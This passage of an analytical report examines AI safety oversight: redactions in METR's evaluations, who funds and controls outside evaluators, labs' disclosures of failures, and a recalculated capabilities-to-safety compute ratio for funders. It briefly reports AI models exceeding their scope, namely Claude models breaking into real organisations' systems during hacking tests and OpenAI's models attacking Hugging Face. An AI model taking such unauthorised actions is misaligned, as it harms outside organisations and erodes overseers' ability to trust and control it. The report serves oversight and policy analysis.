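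METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who could not see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

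Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, where it had a full veto, but removed a great deal from the November evaluation, where it didn't. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only a finished report, while the November evaluators had seen far more confidential material. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but they can publish less of it.

Redaction can matter less for some research questions than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Involving four companies may also have discouraged heavy redaction, since a company that redacted far more than the others would stand out.

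In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so the more urgent job is to produce concrete evidence. If evaluators publish it, researchers at other labs can copy what works, and outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, can join the argument about standards. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a lab to choose friendly ones.

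The best objection to demanding publishable evidence is that evaluators could lose access to the most informative evidence. A lab might show METR its training methods on condition that nobody else sees them, and refuse if METR insisted on publishing. Cotra accepts that redactions are unavoidable. Even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which she considers fairly open, included an account of its methods but not the prompts or code.

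### Who pays, who controls access and who may publish

Several arrangements try to combine a lab's resources with the judgment of people who don't work for it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Largely the labs, by agreement | The institute |
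| Anthropic's fellowships | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fellows, who normally aim for a public paper |
| Grants from the Alignment Project | The UK government, labs and other backers | The labs, if a project needs private models | Usually the researchers |
| Standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear, but probably the companies at first | Probably the companies | Unclear |

In every row, the labs control most or all access to their own models. Outside funding gives researchers independence in other respects, but they still need the company's consent to use an unreleased model.

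Embedded evaluators come closest to seeing what employees can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some serious dangers come from models a company uses internally, and these depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator. The argument still seems right, because no test of a released model can show what an earlier version did inside the company.

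Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes noted. Embedded evaluators may also depend on the company in ways unrelated to money. They work beside its staff, and a company that dislikes their reports might decline to renew the arrangement. METR published harsh reviews both before and after it got deeper access, which is good evidence that this dependence has not yet silenced it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. A consulting firm may want other business from the companies it evaluates, so its contract would need particularly close attention.

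A public institute has the advantage that its budget doesn't depend on a lab's goodwill. The UK institute used that freedom in August 2026, when it reported that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. It published this even though the report was awkward for the institute too, because it had deliberately left internet access on during the tests, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, alongside a second report from the institute.

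Lab-funded fellowships and grants can also pay for projects on open models, which need no special access. But whoever chooses the projects influences what the researchers study. In its 2025 call for fellows, Anthropic asked for projects that fitted its research priorities and aimed to produce a public result, such as a paper. A fellow who hopes to work there afterwards may also avoid subjects the company dislikes. A fund with several backers, such as the Alignment Project, reduces the influence of any one lab, though its corporate backers might all prefer to avoid the same question.

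The newest plan is for a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Companies that build frontier models know which safety measures are practical, and each has a reason to stop its rivals from skimping on safety. A shared standard could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since no company would have to be cautious alone. However, all three would benefit from a standard that they already meet, and a body that they fund and can leave would struggle to set one that any of them badly fails. A good early test of its independence will be whether it can publish a company's failure without that company's consent. If Cotra is right that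 the field lacks the evidence to set standards, the body will also need access to private data before it has much to enforce.

### What labs publish about their own failures

Defenders of embedded research can point to many findings that a company would rather not announce. In the August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. It also disclosed a failure that The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered more serious. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats.

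The same report describes unrestricted agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for this candour, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, one of which contained the fourth incident. The company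 then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic disclosed both the incidents and the mistake in its first search, which is evidence against the view that labs publish only good news. The company found the fourth incident while preparing records for someone else to read, so outside access can help even before an evaluator writes anything.

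There was outside pressure to make many of these disclosures, however. Anthropic had to tell the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and any of them could have publicised the incident. The UK institute had already reported the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's own policy requires regular risk reports, and METR was going to read the August one. The disclosures may still be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of what a company does with an embarrassing result that only its own researchers know about.

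A company can also be open about an event and still explain it too favourably. Critics of Anthropic point to a letter in which it told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not why they then attacked real systems, which is the question an alignment researcher would ask.

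As with warnings about releases, readers can't tell from the published cases how many unwelcome findings went unpublished. A lab that publishes every unwelcome finding can look the same from outside as one that publishes only the mildest. To tell them apart, readers would need to learn of findings by some route other than the lab's own publications.

An evaluator with free access could provide that. Suppose a lab has published eight incidents, and evaluators who search the company's records without using its list find ten, of which four are among the eight. The lab's list then contains 40 percent of the incidents that the evaluators found. If it contains about the same fraction of all incidents, the total is

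8 / 0.4 = 20

and the lab has missed or withheld about 12. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It gives too low a total if some incidents are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, which is likely here. The evaluators would also have to choose which records to search, and the company would have to let them publish the count even if it redacted every detail of the incidents.

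## The funding comparison recalculated

Three quantities are enough to correct the usual funding ratio:

- B is a lab's yearly spending on research compute.
- s is its safety share of that compute.
- O is a year of outside safety spending, from grants and public budgets.

The usual ratio is B / O, which counts a safety team's chips as capabilities spending. The corrected ratio moves them to the other side:

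(1 − s)B / (sB + O)

Here sB is the compute the embedded safety team uses, and (1 − s)B is the rest of the research compute, which counts as capabilities spending in the formula. Neither term includes compute used to serve customers.

The formula leaves out what the lab pays its researchers, but O includes salaries because grants pay for people as well as chips. The corrected ratio therefore still undercounts embedded safety work relative to outside work.

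### A worked example

If B is $30 billion and O is $0.3 billion, the usual ratio is 100 to 1. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real lab or year.

If the lab's safety share is 6 percent, as Anthropic measured in July 2026, its safety team uses $1.8 billion of compute. The corrected ratio is 28.2 / (1.8 + 0.3), or about 13 to 1. At 1.5 percent, the safety team uses $0.45 billion and the ratio is about 39 to 1.

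The lower share is the midpoint of the 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team. That range referred to all of OpenAI's compute, so the midpoint would be about 2 percent of research compute, given how the company split its compute between research and other uses in 2024. The range also covered only one team.

Including salaries would change the result more at the lower share. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $1 million each, and capability researchers cost ten times as much in total, adding both groups' pay lowers the ratio from 39 to 31 at a 1.5 percent share, but only from 13.4 to 13.0 at 6 percent.

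### The same calculation with real totals

The correction is smaller with real totals than in the example, mainly because outside funding has grown so much. The table combines the spending and funding totals from the start of the report with the assumption that half of OpenAI's 2026 compute goes to research. The last column shows the safety share at which embedded compute would exceed all outside spending.

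| | B | O | Usual ratio | Corrected, s = 1.5% | Corrected, s = 6% | Share at which sB passes O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | $30bn | $0.3bn | 100 | 39 | 13 | 1% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $12.3bn | $0.65bn | 19 | 14 | 8 | 5.3% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $25bn | $1.9bn | 13 | 11 | 7 | 7.6% |
| Five frontier labs, 2026 | $88bn | $1.9bn | 46 | 27 | 12 | 2.2% |

The five-lab figure of $88 billion is very rough. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 28 percent of the five labs' capacity at the end of 2025. The figure is based on the assumptions that this share held in 2026, that every lab put half its compute into research, and that they all paid the same for equivalent chips. Google, which designs its own chips, probably pays less.

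The OpenAI row compares one company with the outside funding for the whole field, which makes the ratio look low. The five-lab row is a fairer comparison, and there the correction cuts the ratio by roughly 40 to 75 percent.

The other four labs' safety shares may be well below Anthropic's. If Anthropic's share is 6 percent and the others average 1.5 percent, the five labs together use about 2.4 percent of their research compute for safety, and the corrected ratio is about 22 to 1. Applying Anthropic's share to all five labs would give a ratio of 12 to 1.

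The outside total is also probably too high. Halving it to $0.95 billion would double the usual five-lab ratio to about 93 to 1, but at a 6 percent share, the corrected ratio would rise only from about 12 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

### Why the safety share matters so much

Embedded safety spending (sB) exceeds all outside safety spending (O) whenever s is greater than O/B. In the assumed example, that threshold is 1 percent. A lab could therefore be the largest funder of safety research in the world while giving safety a share most people would consider tiny.

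Rewriting the formula makes a second result easier to see:

corrected ratio = (1 − s)/s × sB/(sB + O)

The first factor is the ratio inside the lab, which is 15.7 to 1 at a 6 percent share. The second is the embedded team's fraction of all safety spending, which is at most one. The corrected ratio therefore can't exceed (1 − s)/s, however much the lab spends. It falls well below that ceiling only if outside funding, O, is large compared with the safety team's compute, sB. For the ratio to be half the ceiling, O would have to equal sB.

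The usual ratio has no ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If B in the example grew 17-fold while O stayed the same, the usual ratio would rise from 100 to 1,700, but the corrected ratio, with s at 6 percent, would rise only from 13.4 to 15.5.

When O is small, the corrected ratio mostly measures how the lab divides its own chips. Halving the example's 13 to 1 ratio would take $2.1 billion a year in new outside money, seven times the original total. The lab could get the same result by raising its safety share from 6 to about 12 percent.

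Dean and Larsen's proposal to move compute away from capabilities research would have a larger effect. In their illustrative lab, capabilities research starts with 16 times as much compute as other research and ends with less than twice as much. No realistic increase in grants would change the ratio that much. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

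### How the counting rules change the answer

The next table starts from the assumed example with a 6 percent safety share and changes one rule at a time. The amounts of dual-purpose work, customer compute and monitoring are also assumed.

| Change | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|
| No change | 13 |
| Add $30bn of customer compute to the capabilities side | 28 |
| Add idle chips, in the proportion Dean and Larsen use | 15 |
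| Leave dual-purpose work, a tenth of B, out of both sides | 12 |
| Count half the dual-purpose work as safety | 7.4 |
| Count all the dual-purpose work as safety | 4.9 |
| Add $1.8bn of safeguard classifiers to the safety side | 7.2 |
| Move $0.6bn of monitoring from capabilities to safety | 10 |
| Value all the lab's compute at half the price | 12 |
| Value all the lab's compute at twice the price | 14 |
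| Value only the safety team's compute at twice the price | 7.2 |

Changing the denominator increases the ratio most. Customer compute belongs in the comparison if the question is a company's total spending on AI, but most of it is used to answer users' requests. A safety share must also be applied to the same total it was measured against. Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to all $60 billion of compute in the second row would mistakenly double the safety team's compute and give a ratio of about 14 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. Using the disputed 12 percent figure from Anthropic's disclosure as its safety share would be a similar error and give about 7 to 1.

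Counting dual-purpose work as safety lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety funding more than any other adjustment, because the safety total is small. Excluding the work from both totals hardly changes the ratio, since that removes only a tenth of the capabilities total. A safety share based on the strict definitions from Dean and Larsen or Westover and Sheffield would therefore tend to give a high ratio.

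The classifier row follows Dean and Larsen's illustrative lab, in which classifiers use as much compute as all research without capability benefits. The monitoring row assumes that monitoring covers a tenth of research compute and adds the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported at OpenAI. If monitoring covered half of research compute, it would cost $3 billion and the ratio would be about 5 to 1, even though the lab would have started no new safety projects.

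Price has little effect on the corrected ratio if it is the same for every chip. Denain and Wu's rental prices differ by a factor of two. The table covers a fourfold range, from half price to twice the price, and over that range the corrected ratio moves only from 12 to 14, while the usual ratio would move from 50 to 200.

Valuing only the safety team's compute at list price is harder to defend. The lab's capability researchers get the same discount, so a funding ratio should value both teams' compute at cost. List prices are useful for estimating what an outside group would have to pay to match an embedded team, for instance one whose researchers use AI agents.

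Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal computing, either, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs. If a safety team's chips did half as much work per dollar as the lab's average chip, its 6 percent share of spending would provide about 3 percent of the computing, and the ratio would be about 24 to 1.

A lab or its critics could choose among these rules to get a capabilities-to-safety ratio that suits them. The ratio is about 3 to 1 if dual-purpose work, classifiers and monitoring all count as safety. It is 28 to 1 if customer compute is added to the capabilities side and nothing extra counts as safety.

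### Why there is no multiplier for authority or independence

Since managers control what an embedded team studies and whether anyone acts on its findings, it is tempting to discount the team's compute. Suppose each dollar of it counts as k dollars of outside money:

(1 − s)B / (ksB + O)

In the example with a 6 percent share, setting k at 0.25 gives a ratio of about 38 to 1, and setting it at 2 gives about 7 to 1. No evidence supports either value over the other, so using the multiplier would make a guess look precise.

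The right value also depends on the question. If someone needs to know whether an unreleased model has a dangerous flaw, the embedded team's compute could be worth many times as much as a grant to a group that can't use the model. But more compute can't make the company's employees independent of it, which matters when the public needs to know whether the company's own risk report is trustworthy.

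Authority doesn't grow with spending in the way a multiplier implies. If a chief executive ignores a finding, it makes little difference to that release whether the test cost $10,000 or $10 million, but the $10,000 test may be enough when a written rule requires the lab to stop.

The value of independence also depends on the reader. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment mattered fairly little to readers who trust METR but a great deal to those who wanted to check its reasoning, so no single discount would be right for both.

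### Three totals to report instead

A better disclosure would give the corrected ratio, if at all, alongside three separate amounts:

- all the compute used for safety research, with dual-purpose work and classifiers on their own lines
- the part under a reserved share, with its baseline and end date
- the compute controlled by people outside the lab

In the last of these, outsiders choose the experiments and the lab can't take the chips back halfway through. It would include chips that a university rents with a grant and any that a lab hands over on those terms. These amounts shouldn't be added together, because they can overlap if a lab reserves some of its safety compute for outsiders.

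Two imaginary labs show what the ratio alone would miss. Each has $30 billion of research compute and a 6 percent safety share.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| All safety compute | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Under a reserved share | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Controlled by outsiders | $0 | $0.1bn |
| Corrected ratio, with O at $0.3bn | 13 | 13 |

Managers at Lab A could cut the whole safety budget next quarter, but managers at Lab B would have to break a promise to cut most of theirs. Outsiders could also run large experiments at Lab B without any manager's approval.

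Anthropic has published enough for a rough estimate of the first total, which is $13–19 million a week in the second quarter of 2026. It has not announced a reserved share of compute, but OpenAI announced one in 2023 and never published how much it delivered.

The third total is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI's first outside assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI, they work in a secure on-site environment, under rules on scope, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The chips they use would count toward the third total only if the assessors, not OpenAI, decide what to run on them.

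Auditors would have to check all three figures. Lifland divides a compute audit into two jobs: confirming that the visible chips are doing what the company says, and making sure there are no others. The second job matters less for the safety totals than for enforcing a limit on capabilities research, since a lab has no reason to hide safety work. But hidden chips used for capabilities would make B too small and the safety share too large.

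Wheatley reported that Anthropic has said everyone should try to narrow the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows. Labs could help do that with little effort by publishing these totals. For the second total, a lab would only have to restate its own promise, and a lab with good records could calculate the others from the same data as its safety share.

### What follows for a funder

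A funder deciding on a grant needs to know its marginal value, meaning how much good the next dollar would do. A funding ratio compares two whole budgets, so it can be a poor guide to that value.

Suppose the value of safety research grows with the square root of the total spent on it. In the example, counting a 6 percent safety share raises the total sevenfold, from $0.3 billion to $2.1 billion. If embedded and outside research are interchangeable, the next dollar is worth only 1/√7, or 38 percent, of what a funder who had overlooked the labs would expect. But if outside researchers do something labs can't do for themselves, the embedded compute doesn't reduce the value of their work, and may increase it, because the labs produce more results that someone needs to check.

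How the correction affects grants depends on the kind of work. If an outside group trains standard research tools for a lab's open model, the lab's own team may be about to release better ones for free. But lab teams also move away from topics, as Google DeepMind's did with sparse autoencoders, and outside work on those topics duplicates much less of the labs' own work.

AI agents could make duplication more common. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If safety researchers there can delegate a similar share of their work to it, the company can run many routine experiments that an outside group might otherwise have proposed.

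*Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, a wiki page written for funders, recommends paying for work that changes how the labs divide their own money, rather than trying to match capabilities spending with more safety research. One example is a $2–5 million campaign for a rule that would make labs give 5 percent of their spending to safety. If the labs spent $200 billion, the rule would direct $10 billion to safety, and the page puts the return at over 1,000 to 1.

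The direction of this argument is right, because the corrected ratio depends heavily on s, but the return is much less certain. To return 1,000 to 1 on average, a $2 million campaign would need a 20 percent chance of winning the full $10 billion, and a $5 million campaign would need a 50 percent chance. Those odds are optimistic for a law the largest AI companies might oppose. A 5 percent rule might also change little. If it applied to research compute, Anthropic was already above 5 percent in the week it measured.

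Even a smaller success, such as raising the safety share by one percentage point for a single year, would move $300 million in the example, as much as all outside funding. A $5 million campaign to achieve this would break even with about a 1.7 percent chance of success if a dollar of embedded compute is worth as much as a dollar of grants, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

The main counterargument, which favors paying outsiders to check the labs, is Lifland's case for third-party audits of compute, ideally with government support. A larger safety budget inside a lab can't supply those audits, and it creates more claims for auditors to verify. Independent checking can therefore fall further short of the need even while total safety spending rises.

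Funding for such work is small by the labs' standards. Redwood Research, which investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That is 2 percent of the safety compute in the example, and it has to pay for research as well as investigations.

These two arguments are compatible. A campaign for a reserved share needs auditors, because otherwise a lab could meet its target by relabelling projects. *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* itself recommends $50–200 million a year for independent evaluation, with an estimated return of 10 to 50 times the cost. Both are arguments against grants for research that a lab would have done anyway with its own chips.

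More money may not quickly produce more checking. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what might happen if Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation began giving on a large scale. In its main scenario, which isn't a forecast, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of that, or 4.2 times the 2025 level, and its capacity doesn't catch up with the available money until 2033.

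In the example with a 6 percent share, setting O at $6.84 billion would lower the corrected ratio to about 3 to 1, while counting only the $0.92 billion that the field could spend well would give about 10 to 1. A ratio based on promised money could therefore improve for years before much of the work was done. Coefficient Giving says its ultimate goal isn't to move money, and it has launched Project Tailwind, a programme to encourage more ambitious new safety initiatives.

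The new money may also make outside funding less independent of the labs. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only some of this will go to AI safety. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, Anthropic's founders provide about 54 percent of the safety money, and the OpenAI Foundation provides the rest.

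A funder whose wealth doesn't depend on AI may therefore do more good than the ratio implies, especially by paying for evaluators who need to criticise those companies. Chen asked others in the field how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied with Claude's estimate of 10 percent and guessed that the true figure was higher. Such a crash could shrink embedded and outside safety budgets at the same time, though another commenter thought safety funding might matter much less then.
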